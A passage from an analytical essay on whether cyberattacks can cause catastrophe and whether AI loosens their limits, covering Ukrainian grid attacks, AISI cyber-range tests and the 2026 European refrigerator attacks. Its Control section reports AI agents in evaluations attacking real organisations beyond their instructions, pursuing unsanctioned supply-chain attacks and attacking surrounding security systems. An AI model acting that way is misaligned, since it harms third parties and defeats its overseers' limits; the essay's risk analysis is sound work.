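| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Encrypted data at about 200 targets, reversibly | Too small to matter |

Ukraine called the election unexpectedly, so the hackers who targeted it had to hurry, and they overlooked the backups. The 2015 grid attackers took far longer, needing five months to get from the companies' office computers to the control systems and another 14 to learn how to operate them. The 2016 malware was more ambitious and could in theory have caused outages lasting a few days, but its developers missed a quirk in how the equipment read network addresses. NotPetya spread quickly and had enormous effects, but nobody could control it once it was released. Sandworm made BadRabbit's encryption reversible and removed the automatic spread,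 and the attack achieved almost nothing.

The pattern fits the theory, but some of the measurements are debatable. The 31 months for the 2016 attack include the 19 months before the 2015 one. If counted from the first blackout, the more ambitious attack took only 12 months, making it the faster of the two. Maschmeyer treats BadRabbit as a more careful successor to NotPetya, but by his own dates Sandworm began work on it three months earlier. Most of BadRabbit's victims were in Russia, which is also odd for a Russian operation that was supposedly under better control. He acknowledges that none of the five cases tested his prediction about what happens when an attacker increases speed alone.

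The need for secrecy limits attackers only if defenders act on the intrusions they find, and defenders haven't always done so. All the utilities hit in 2015 had found signs of the intrusion months earlier, but none reported it or acted on it.

A larger problem is that Maschmeyer judges the operations by what Russia gained, while the risk of catastrophe depends on the harm to victims. By his standard, four of the five operations achieved very little, and even NotPetya failed to turn Ukraine away from the European Union. But NotPetya caused more financial damage than any other cyberattack on record. An attacker who doesn't care about control can trade it for speed and scale. Sandworm did so in six months, with code that one Ukrainian expert called "technically simple".

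BadRabbit also suggests that some of the limits are voluntary. Sandworm had a worm that spread by itself and destroyed data, but chose to release something milder. Maschmeyer thinks the trade-off explains the low intensity of cyber conflict better than tacit rules between states do, but here the attackers seem to have held back from something they had already shown they could do, and they could change their minds.

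He also exempts ransomware and attacks that flood a website with traffic, arguing that they matter little in competition between states. That is reasonable in a theory of international politics, but it leaves out the attacks most likely to close hospitals.

Healey (2022) argued that the theory ignores several key factors. In his reply, Maschmeyer (2022) stressed that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and urgent. This is a good reason to doubt that a government could improvise a national blackout during a crisis. It is less reassuring about a government that began preparing years earlier, as the US says China has done through Volt Typhoon. However, the discovery of that group supports Maschmeyer's claim that slow operations tend to be found. Maschmeyer names rivalry between the United States and China as one of two situations in which cyberattacks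 are most likely to be worthwhile.

Even if "unicorns", operations that are both brilliant and lucky, are rare, they could account for most of the expected loss. As a made-up example, if one operation in 200 were a unicorn and states launched ten operations a year, a unicorn would occur every 20 years on average. Five cases are too few to show whether the true rate is one in 20 or one in 2,000.

### The evidence from wartime

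In *Invisible Digital Front* (2019), Nadiya Kostyuk and Yuri Zhukov found that cyberattacks had little or no effect on the fighting in Ukraine. Maschmeyer cites their work as evidence that hacking was irrelevant to Russia's military gains in Crimea and Donbas. Kostyuk and Zhukov's result concerns the battlefield, however, and NotPetya and the attacks on the power grid mainly hurt civilians and companies far from the front.

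Many people expected Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 to bring much worse cyberattacks than it did. Lawfare's *Cyber Conflict and Subversion in the Russia-Ukraine War* concludes that most cyber operations in the war have been strategically inconsequential, but lists four exceptions. The AcidRain malware knocked out satellite communications, and other attacks disrupted the telecoms company Ukrtelecom, the power grid in 2022, and the mobile operator Kyivstar in 2023. It also suggests that hackers are increasingly combining cyber operations with traditional subversion, such as using human agents. Maschmeyer had predicted that this combination would work best.

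In *Goodbye Cyberwar*, Maschmeyer and Dunn Cavelty argued that the war in Ukraine confirmed that cyber operations are too slow, too weak or too volatile to be useful in military operations. The attack that cut off Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, is the strongest evidence against this view because it came closer than the other attacks to shutting down an essential service nationwide. But Ukraine had other networks, and Kyivstar began restoring service within days.

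Ukraine's experience is good evidence that a leading cyber power could not easily cause a lasting national collapse by hacking during a major war against a neighbour it knows well. It is weaker evidence about how such an attack would affect a country that had not already faced years of them. Russia also had less need to hack Ukrainian power stations because it could bomb them. A state that can't reach its enemy with missiles might put more effort into cyberattacks.

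The 2026 war with Iran was closer to that situation, because Iran had few ways to strike the American mainland. Lawson judged cyberattacks the least effective of Iran's responses, which fits Gartzke's view that hacking does little for the weaker side.

In RUSI's *AI and Cyber* (2025), Johansmeyer used Rid's and Gartzke's arguments to counter fears about AI, and thought AI was unlikely to remove the limits of cyberattacks as weapons. He complained that the warnings relied on words like "could" and "may" because there was so little experience of such attacks. There is much more experience now, and it is far more relevant to some of the limits the sceptics described than to others.

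### The limits claimed

Between them, the sceptics describe seven limits on cyberattacks. Skill, knowledge of the target, control and reliability restrict what an attacker can do. Motive and fear of retaliation affect what an attacker chooses to do, and recovery limits how long the damage lasts. Much of the protection exists because few attackers have both the ability to cause a catastrophe and little to lose from one.

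| Limit | The claim | Whom it restrains least |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and labour | Serious operations take experts months or years | Major states, and anyone who can buy or automate expertise |
| Knowledge of the target | Attackers have to learn how a particular system works | Insiders, and authors of worms that exploit common software |
| Control | The further an attack spreads, the harder it is to steer | Attackers who don't care whom they hit |
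| Reliability | Small mistakes can ruin years of work | Attackers who can try many times |
| Motive | Destruction alone rarely wins anything | Extortionists, people who want destruction for its own sake, and agents running out of control |
| Fear of retaliation | A strong victim can respond with more than hacking | Criminals who expect to escape, and states already at war |
| Recovery by defenders | Victims restore service before the damage becomes decisive | Attackers who destroy data and backups, or hit too many victims for repair teams to help |

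## Does AI remove the limits on cyberattacks?

AI has not completely removed any of the seven limits. It has greatly reduced the skill and labour needed to break in, but it gives almost nobody a new reason to attack. The tests of 2026 mostly measured break-ins, so they provide little evidence about whether an AI-run attack could outlast the victim's efforts to restore service.

| Limit | Verdict | Whom or what it still protects most |
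|---|---|---|
| Skill and labour | Loosened the most | Networks with alert staff on watch |
| Knowledge of the target | Loosened for office networks, unknown for industrial plants | Plants with unusual or undocumented equipment |
| Control | Unchanged, perhaps tighter | Targets of states that care whom they hit |
| Reliability | Loosened where attackers can retry, otherwise unknown | Systems that give an attacker one chance |
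| Motive | Unchanged | Anything whose destruction would earn nothing |
| Fear of retaliation | Unchanged for states, but more attackers now fall outside it | Countries that can punish the attacker |
| Recovery by defenders | Unknown | Equipment that crews can run by hand |

### Skill and labour

The strongest evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models on "cyber ranges", or simulated networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results for a much harder range.

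Zero Energy simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. Unlike in The Last Ones, the designers planted no route for models to find. Each model's only objective was to gain administrator control of the research systems, and the designers gave no advice on how to do it.

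| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A hobbyist's $1,000 budget on the RAND scale would cover five typical GPT-6.2 Astra runs.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack, though. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated protection but no security staff, so the test doesn't show whether a model could hide from people looking for it. A setup error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started as if they already had a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The software lacked recent security fixes, and one of Windows' built-in protections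 was off because it worked badly in the simulation.

Other conditions may have made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and a small network without cloud services or real users offers fewer ways in. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve it. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes. Some press coverage compared this with the five months AISI spent building the range, but the time needed to build a network doesn't show how long human attackers would have needed to break into it.

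AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" rating. A model gets this rating if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, and write working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) announced that Astra was the first model to reach this level. In tests led by experts, it had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and written working exploits for them. AISI's test is relevant to the second condition, although a network with nobody on duty is easier to attack than a hardened target would normally be. Results were weaker in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, in which the security firm Irregular tested the model's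 ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" grade. The evidence therefore looks stronger for the second condition than for the first, and meeting either one is enough for the rating.

AI has so far given criminals speed and numbers more than new abilities. On 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, which it attributed largely to ready-made hacking tools and cheap open models. It added that none of the weaknesses used were new, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, suggests this is because attackers want easy money and flaws that are years old still provide it. In September he had seen no increase in the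 use of zero-days, though Attar and Habib reported one. Even if Attar and Habib are right, most victims in 2026 were probably attacked through weaknesses that could have been fixed long before.

### Knowledge of the target

This limit has two parts, because learning how an office network fits together is very different from learning how to wreck a power station.

In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find bugs and write exploits but struggled to decide which bugs were worth exploiting, according to Axios. The Astra models did far better in Zero Energy, where they investigated an unfamiliar network by forming and testing hypotheses. AISI had not seen this on its earlier ranges. If a model can do in a day what used to take a team weeks, an attacker no longer needs much prior knowledge of an office network.

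The evidence on industrial plants is much thinner. A newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. But the designers of a simulation have to make it solvable from inside the computer, and a real plant may not be. The hackers who cut off power in Ukraine in 2015 spent 14 months learning to operate the control systems. Some of that knowledge is about how particular machines behave under load, and it may not be written down anywhere for a model to learn.

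AI may matter more because it can study many plants at once. A national blackout requires access to dozens of utilities with different equipment, and few governments have enough specialists to work on them all. A hundred AI agents could each work on a different utility, but no one knows whether they would learn enough from stolen manuals and network traffic.

### Control

Maschmeyer argued that attackers who want more speed or intensity usually have to give up some control. AI could ease this trade-off. If a model reduces the time needed to study a target from months to days, the attacker can use the time saved to make sure the attack hits only the intended machines. However, the attacker would also hand decisions to agents that don't reliably stay within their instructions.

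On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine evaluation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that agents under test had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The agents' instructions had listed the networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits. OpenAI reported 19 events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another laboratory's models.

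AISI had allowed internet access and disabled some safety filters, and it accepted that its choices "to some degree" enabled the behaviour, but CyberScoop reported that it had not expected anything so severe. On 23 October, AISI published an investigation into why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. Such an attack compromises software or a supplier that other organisations rely on, so it can easily spread beyond the intended victim.

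It isn't clear that newer models are easier to control. In an OpenAI test based on the Hugging Face attack, models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. But on 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings can be true because good behaviour in one kind of test may not carry over to another. Attackers who rehearse a precise attack therefore can't assume that agents that obey in rehearsal will obey on the real network.

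A government that wants to disable one enemy power company without affecting an ally's hospitals therefore gains less from AI than AI's speed suggests, and the trade-off may even have worsened for that government. The trade-off already mattered little to criminals who don't mind stray damage.

### Reliability

The Astra models succeeded in all twelve completed runs of Zero Energy, whereas the best model in April finished the easier range less than a third of the time. The Astra models' true success rate could still be below 100%, but it is probably above 78%, because at that rate they would succeed in all twelve runs only about 5% of the time. These results come from a single network, with the same layout and the same setup error in every run.

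Models are also becoming reliable at longer tasks. AISI measures tasks by how long a human expert would need, and tracks the length that models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the revised rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year instead of nearly tripling. Newer models have exceeded the faster trend.

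Even an unreliable model is useful to an attacker who can keep trying after failures, such as a gang choosing among thousands of weak companies. It is much less useful against a power grid, where one failed attempt could alert every utility, or where the final command has to work the first time. AI might have caught the wrong addresses that spoiled the 2016 attack on Kyiv's power supply, but no public test has measured how well models avoid such errors on live equipment.

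### Motive and retaliation

Gartzke's point about motive can be written as a simple condition. A calculating attacker goes ahead only if the expected gain exceeds the expected cost:

*p × G > C + q × R*

Here *p* is the chance that the attack works, *G* is what success is worth to the attacker, *C* is the cost of the operation, *q* is the chance that the victim identifies and punishes the attacker, and *R* is the harm that punishment does to the attacker. AI raises *p* and lowers *C* but has little effect on *G* or *R*.

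In a hypothetical example, a state would gain $1 billion from blacking out a rival in peacetime but face a 50% chance of retaliation that would cost it $100 billion. Even if AI made the attack free and certain to work, the state would lose $49 billion on average. A small group in the same example values the destruction at $1 million and doesn't fear punishment. With a 10% chance of success, its expected gain is $100,000 before costs, so it would attempt an operation that cost $10,000 but not one that cost $10 million.

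NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) judges that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes the first large campaign that AI ran almost by itself, which Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, as espionage. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, linked 200 attacks on British critical infrastructure in that period to hostile states. None of these attacks was catastrophic, which suggests that the states behind them wanted something less than catastrophe or feared the response.

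Wider access therefore matters more for attackers who can't be deterred. The threat of retaliation restrains the most capable states whether or not they have better models. But the world also has roughly one million hobbyist hackers. If one in 10,000 of them (an invented figure) wanted to cause mass destruction, that would be 100 people, and until recently they would have lacked the skill. Once they have the means, the threat of punishment won't stop those who expect to escape it or don't care. It also won't stop an AI agent acting outside its instructions, which OpenAI treats as a route to severe harm separate from deliberate misuse.

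Developers can still decide who gets access to the strongest models. OpenAI offers Astra's most advanced hacking abilities only to approved security users. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the model's cyber restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Access to open models isn't controlled in this way. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that they are much cheaper to run and users can easily bypass their safeguards.

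In July, AISI found that leading open models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months in 2025. If the gap stays at four to seven months, open models would match GPT-6 Astra, released in early September, between January and April 2027. AISI cautions that it can't predict from this finding whether open models will repeat the recent jumps that began with Mythos Preview.

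### Do defenders gain in the long run?

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, gave the best-known argument for optimism in Transformer's *AI cyberrisk might be a bit overhyped*, from about September 2025. Attackers and defenders can both use AI to find flaws, but when defenders find one, they fix it. He suggested that within ten years, programming tools could find flaws automatically so that developers fix them before release, though he called the period before then "kind of scary".

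The argument works if developers remove flaws faster than new code adds them. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, developers use AI to find and fix 10% of the remaining ones each month, and new code adds 20 a month. The number of flaws would fall and level off near 200, where developers would fix about 20 a month, as many as new code adds. Attackers would have far fewer flaws to choose from, but some would always remain.

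Software developers are already fixing flaws on a large scale. Horne said on 3 November that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports his warning that AI can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a once unimaginable scale.

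But a fix protects only the machines that install it, and attackers can study it to find the flaw it corrects. If attackers now take 11 days on average to exploit a disclosed flaw, as Attar and Habib found, an organisation that takes 30 days to install each fix is exposed for 19 days. Such an organisation used to finish installing a fix at about the time attacks began. Installing every fix immediately is also risky, since rushed patches seem to have caused many of November's outages.

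Defenders also have to be careful in ways that attackers don't. An attacker whose agent crashes a network can move on to another, but a hospital can't let a defensive agent crash its own. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that Dave Chismon of the NCSC argued in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. The gap is probably widest for defenders with the least money and the oldest equipment. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* singles out open-source projects, smaller businesses, and the ageing control systems of water and electricity utilities as needing outside help.

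OpenAI has offered some of that help through a $1 billion, six-month programme of subsidised access, training and support, described in The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. The article points out that the programme also places OpenAI's models inside the systems that run water treatment and regional banking. That could make defence cheaper while creating the kind of shared dependence that worries scenario writers. Access to a model also doesn't replace a 20-year-old controller that no longer receives updates.

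In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) doubts that there is a single answer. He collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, such as that they need only one success and can choose when to strike, and nine that it favours defenders, such as that they can observe their own networks and outnumber the attackers. He then considered how AI might affect each of these and 48 further claims about cyber conflict. He found 44 likely effects, pointing in different directions, and called his assessments preliminary.

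Lohn also points out that people use "offence-defence balance" to mean several things, including the cost of attacking, the likelihood of conflict and the extent of the damage. AI clearly helped attackers in 2026 by lowering the cost of attacking. But the extent of the damage is what matters for a catastrophe, and that could shift in defenders' favour, even as cheap intrusions multiply, if fixes remove the few flaws that would let a worm reach millions of machines.

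Part of Schneier's assessment is now out of date. He said in 2025 that early attempts to have an AI break into a network on its own had produced results that "aren't great", and that he wasn't worried. Models have since passed Zero Energy, which is close to the test he had in mind. But he had expected them to improve, and his main prediction was about the next decade, so one bad year for defenders doesn't refute it.

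Others have changed their views more. In the same article, Halstead described his team's views as fairly "cyber-chill" and said that AI able to break into the most secure systems would be "very close to AGI" (AI with broadly human-level abilities). He and Righetti later recognised a dramatic improvement in exploit-writing. The NCSC had seen no clear rise in attacks by September, and officials said much the same in early November, but three weeks later the agency reported a clear rise that had begun in September. After Zero Energy, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) said that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

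### Recovery by defenders

Fixing flaws reduces the number of successful attacks, but how long those attacks cause harm depends on recovery, which the 2026 tests barely cover. In Zero Energy, a model won as soon as it gained administrator control, and nobody tried to remove it or rebuild the network. The test therefore can't show whether a model could keep its access or do lasting damage while people tried to stop it.

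October's shortage of response teams suggests that AI could weaken this limit without any new technique, by increasing the number of victims. AI could also relieve such shortages by helping ordinary staff find intruders and rebuild wiped computers. But many defenders would use a model over the internet, so it might be unavailable in the kind of blackout or cloud failure that would need the most repair work. AI has also changed little about the crew, truck and practised plan needed to close a substation's breakers by hand.

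## Can a cyberattack kill large numbers of people?

No publicly known cyberattack has killed large numbers of people, but a cyberattack probably could. The best evidence of deaths comes from American hospitals. Researchers estimate that between 2016 and 2021, ransomware attacks on these hospitals killed 42 to 67 patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. Cyberattacks on industrial equipment have wrecked machines and started fires, but none is known to have killed anyone.

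A cyberattack could kill people directly by making equipment injure them, for example if a chemical plant explodes or leaks toxic gas. It could also kill people by stopping a service that keeps them alive, for example if a hospital loses its records and laboratory results, or a long power cut leaves homes without heating.

### What stands between a hacker and an explosion

An accident at a single industrial plant can kill thousands of people, as happened in 1984 when a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas. Several of the plant's safety systems were out of service at the time, and no hacker was involved. An attacker trying to cause such a disaster by hacking a well-run plant would face four obstacles.

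The first is knowledge of the process. An intruder at an operator's screen can change hundreds of settings, but most changes would only spoil the product or stop production. Plants are designed to stop when something looks wrong, so an intruder who doesn't understand the process will usually cause a shutdown.

The second is the plant's separate safety system, which has its own sensors and controllers. The third is mechanical protection, such as a relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high, whatever the computers are doing. The fourth is the staff, who can often close valves or cut the power by hand if they notice the problem in time.

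A plant that is very safe against accidents can be much less safe against attacks. Engineers estimate the risk of an accident by multiplying the chances that each protection fails. Suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years, and the safety system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the tank bursts about once in 100,000 years. But an attacker can disable the safety system and then raise the pressure on purpose. That leaves only the relief valve, so each attempt has a 1% chance of bursting the tank.

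### How far have attacks on equipment got?

| Incident | How far it got | What stopped or limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora test, US, 2007 | Researchers wrecked a large generator | It was a test on one machine |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | Broke about 1,000 centrifuges | The code was built for slow, secret damage, and Iran replaced the machines |
| German steel mill, reported in 2014 | "Massive" damage after a blast furnace failed to shut down properly | Unknown |
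| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | About 230,000 people lost power | Staff switched to manual control |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Part of Kyiv lost power | The attackers made mistakes |
| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Attackers reached a plant's safety system | The safety system shut the plant down |
| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Damaged control equipment at about 30 wind and solar farms | The farms kept generating, and security software protected a heating plant |

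In the Aurora test, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory sent commands that reconnected a 27-ton diesel generator to the grid out of sync until it shook itself apart. This showed that commands alone can destroy heavy machinery. It didn't show that an outsider could gain the access needed to send them, and utilities can install devices that block this kind of attack.

The German case is the hardest to interpret, because nearly everything known about it comes from one short passage in the annual report of the country's cybersecurity agency, the BSI. The intruders used phishing emails to enter the office network and then moved into the production network, where so many components failed that staff could not shut down the furnace properly. The agency never named the mill, and nobody has established whether the intruders meant to damage the furnace. If they didn't, the case suggests that intruders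 can do serious physical damage by accident, and AI agents operating in unfamiliar systems might do the same.

The attackers in Kyiv may have wanted more than a short blackout. In 2019, Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos argued that the malware was also meant to disable devices that protect grid equipment, so that engineers hurrying to restore power by hand would wreck the equipment. He inferred this from the code, because that part of the attack failed.

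The Triton malware came closest to causing a disaster with many deaths. A Saudi petrochemical plant shut down unexpectedly in June 2017 and again in August. The security firm FireEye found that intruders had reached the safety controllers and were trying to reprogramme them. A physical key that should have blocked reprogramming had been left in the wrong position, but the controllers' built-in checks detected an inconsistency and shut the plant down safely. In 2020, the US Treasury sanctioned a Russian government research institute that it linked to the malware.

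To cause an explosion, the Triton attackers would have had to push the plant itself into a dangerous state as well as tamper with its safety system. Nobody outside the group knows whether they intended to, so it would be wrong to say that an explosion nearly happened. But there is no innocent reason to tamper secretly with a safety system, and the attackers were exposed only because they made an error.

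The Polish attack took place on 29 December 2025, in freezing weather. Poland's national response team, CERT Polska, found that the attackers had damaged equipment linking the wind and solar farms to the grid operators, who could no longer control the farms remotely. The farms kept producing electricity. The attackers had also spent a long time inside the network of a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million people, but security software blocked their data-wiping program. In January 2024, a smaller attack in Lviv, Ukraine, did cut off heating. According to Dragos, more than 600 apartment buildings went without it for about two days in sub-zero temperatures.

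Some attackers may have chosen to spare people. In June 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow published a video of a fire at an Iranian steelworks and claimed to have timed its attack so that no workers would be hurt. If that is true, the workers were safe because the group held back, and a different group might not.

Several of these attacks fell short because the attackers made mistakes or held back, so the defences don't deserve all the credit. But even skilled teams with years to prepare have struggled to get past every protection at a single site.

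### Incidents that turned out differently

Investigators have not been able to confirm some of the most alarming cases. In February 2021, a Florida sheriff announced that an intruder had tried to poison the water supply of Oldsmar, a city of about 15,000 people. Someone had raised the setting for lye, a caustic chemical used in water treatment, from 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator saw the change and reversed it immediately. Two years later, the former city manager called the episode a "non-event" and said an employee had probably caused it by mistake. The FBI said it had not been able to confirm a targeted intrusion. Even by the sheriff's account, the water would have taken more than a day to reach anyone's tap and would have passed other sensors on the way.

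A 2011 claim of a cyberattack in Illinois was discredited more quickly. A leaked official report blamed a hacker in Russia for burning out a water pump near Springfield, but federal investigators found no evidence of an attack. The login from Russia came from a contractor who was on holiday there and had checked the system at the utility's request.

The oldest and most spectacular claim concerns an enormous pipeline explosion in Siberia in 1982. Thomas Reed, a former US Air Force secretary, wrote in a 2004 memoir that software sabotaged by the CIA had caused it. No public Soviet evidence has confirmed his account, and Rid doubted it when he reviewed the history of cyberwar.

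Anyone who counts such cases will overestimate how often attackers have come close to killing people. Underestimates are also possible, because an attack on a plant can look like an ordinary malfunction. Staff at the Saudi plant did not recognise the first shutdown, in June 2017, as an attack, and the intruders remained in the network until the second shutdown.

### The refrigerator attacks of 2026

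On the night of 11 to 12 October 2026, attackers took control of refrigerators and freezers in hundreds of French supermarkets and heated them. They started continuous defrosting and set the target temperature to 50°C, according to Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026). CBS News' *Hackers turn up the heat in refrigerators at hundreds of supermarkets* (2026) names E. Leclerc, Intermarché and Coopérative U, three of the country's largest chains, among the victims. Newsday's *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (2026) reports that the heating lasted about six hours and affected roughly 700 of France's 10,000 supermarkets.

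AFP reported that Paris prosecutors had linked the attack to outbreaks of fire. Refrigerators often defrost by heating themselves, so hours of continuous defrosting may have overheated some equipment. The fires show that a crude attack can endanger people even if the attacker only wants to spoil food. No one is known to have died.

Intermarché told reporters that it had lost "tens of millions of euros" in a day, while the French broadcaster BFMTV put the total losses at several million. According to early reports, the incident affected about 300 Intermarché stores and stores of its sister chain Netto, combined. A €20 million loss would come to about €67,000 per store, which seems high for spoiled food alone but might be possible with lost sales included. Even a €50 million loss would be less than a thousandth of the damage in a $100 billion catastrophe.

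One of the luckier shops, a Paris supermarket, saved most of its fresh fruit and vegetables because an alarm alerted a supplier at 4 a.m., although its freezers had already reached nearly 40°C. Roland Lescure, the finance minister, said the country's food supply was not at risk. A cyber incident also stopped home deliveries at a Dutch supermarket group that week, but the Dutch authorities saw no reason to think it was connected.

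The second wave came three weeks later, in the early hours of 2 November. Martin (2026), in *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe*, reported more than 50 affected stores in Belgium and others in Sweden, Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. EconoTimes' *Suspected Cyberattacks Disrupt European Grocer Refrigeration as UK Warns of AI Risk* (2026) reports that the wave hit 15 of Carrefour's more than 700 Belgian stores and 13 SuperValu stores in Ireland. Kovacs (2026), in *Over 100 European Stores Hit as Supermarket Fridge Attacks Return*, put the total above 100. Reports from Portugal, Italy, Finland, Germany and Romania followed, along with attempted attacks on British meat processors, according to DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026).

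In the most dangerous incident that day, attackers compromised the remote monitoring system of a company that supplies refrigeration to France's national blood service, and the settings of cold rooms at three of the service's sites changed. The rooms held plasma for transfusions and for making medicines. Lecourrier.vn's *Des chambres froides de l’Établissement français du sang victimes d’une cyberattaque* (2026) cites a report in the weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* that rooms normally kept at −30°C had been set to 110°C. The blood service, EFS (2026), said that its alarms caught the change quickly, that staff secured the stock or moved it elsewhere, and that it lost no blood products.

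The blood service's monitoring did not depend on the refrigeration supplier, so it served much the same purpose as a separate safety system in a chemical plant. Independent monitoring matters because security researchers had already shown that a hacked controller of a type used in supermarkets could stop cooling while displaying normal temperatures to staff. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets*, reports that the researchers had found more than 2,700 such devices exposed to the internet. Nobody has established whether the October attackers used the flaws they found.

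### Who attacked the refrigerators, and did they use AI?

On 9 November, France blamed Iran's Revolutionary Guards for the attacks, which the foreign minister called the first large-scale cyber sabotage on French territory, according to Al-Monitor's *France says Iran behind 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on fridges* (2026). Prosecutors are investigating the leaders of Shahid Kaveh, a cyber unit of the Guards. The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) also links the unit to a wave of attacks on American industrial devices in 2024. The evidence prosecutors have described includes the use of Farsi and internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. An attacker could fake both, so the public evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, though the government may have better evidence that it hasn't released.

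Others disagree. Two pro-Russian hacker groups claimed responsibility in a video, but DomainTools Investigations notes that everything in it was already public. Romania's cybersecurity director did not suspect a state. France's accusation covers only the French supermarkets, and someone else could have carried out the second wave in imitation of the first.

The disagreement is possible because the attack was so easy. DomainTools Investigations calls the method "trivial" and says the attacker exploited default passwords and settings on devices that anyone could reach over the internet. François Deruty, a former operations director at the French cybersecurity agency, blamed unpatched software flaws. Either way, the attacker needed less skill and patience than the teams that attacked Ukraine's grid.

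There is no public evidence that AI played a part, and Belgium's cybersecurity centre said it didn't know whether it had. EconoTimes describes a laboratory test in which AI reproduced known flaws in refrigeration controllers in about 28 minutes, but gives no evidence linking the test to the attacks. If the attacker did use AI, it would have saved some time but not made anything newly possible. Martin reports that attackers had already used controllers of the same make against shops in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and against 40 stores in Israel.

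### Are many small devices easier to attack than one large plant?

Small devices are easier targets than a power grid for attackers who want to cause widespread disruption. The attackers on Ukraine's grid in 2015 prepared for 19 months and cut power for hours. The attackers on refrigeration controllers hit about 700 sites in one night with one method, and they needed almost no knowledge of the process because it is obvious that a freezer should be cold. Owners of small devices also tend to have no security staff. The makers said most of the affected controllers were discontinued and no longer received security updates. Until December 2027, the EU will not require manufacturers to support such products for their expected lifetime. Some of the affected units in Belgium needed physical changes as well as new software.

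Killing many people by attacking many separate devices is harder, because each device can usually do only a little harm. Suppose an attack on a supermarket's refrigeration has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a fire that kills one person. Attacking 700 stores would then cause 0.7 deaths on average, and an attacker would have to hit a million stores to cause an average of 1,000 deaths. Each store also has its own alarms and staff. A chemical plant has far more protections, but one failure there can kill thousands.

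Small devices are more dangerous when they all depend on the same larger system. In *BlackIoT* (2018), Soltan, Mittal and Poor simulated an attacker hijacking large numbers of air conditioners and heaters and switching them on or off together. They found that the sudden change in demand could cause blackouts. The following year, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick replied in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* that the grid's existing protections would usually cut off some customers before the whole system collapsed. The Polish attack fits the reply better, because CERT Polska concluded that losing all of the roughly 30 farms would not have destabilised the national grid, though losing a much larger number might.

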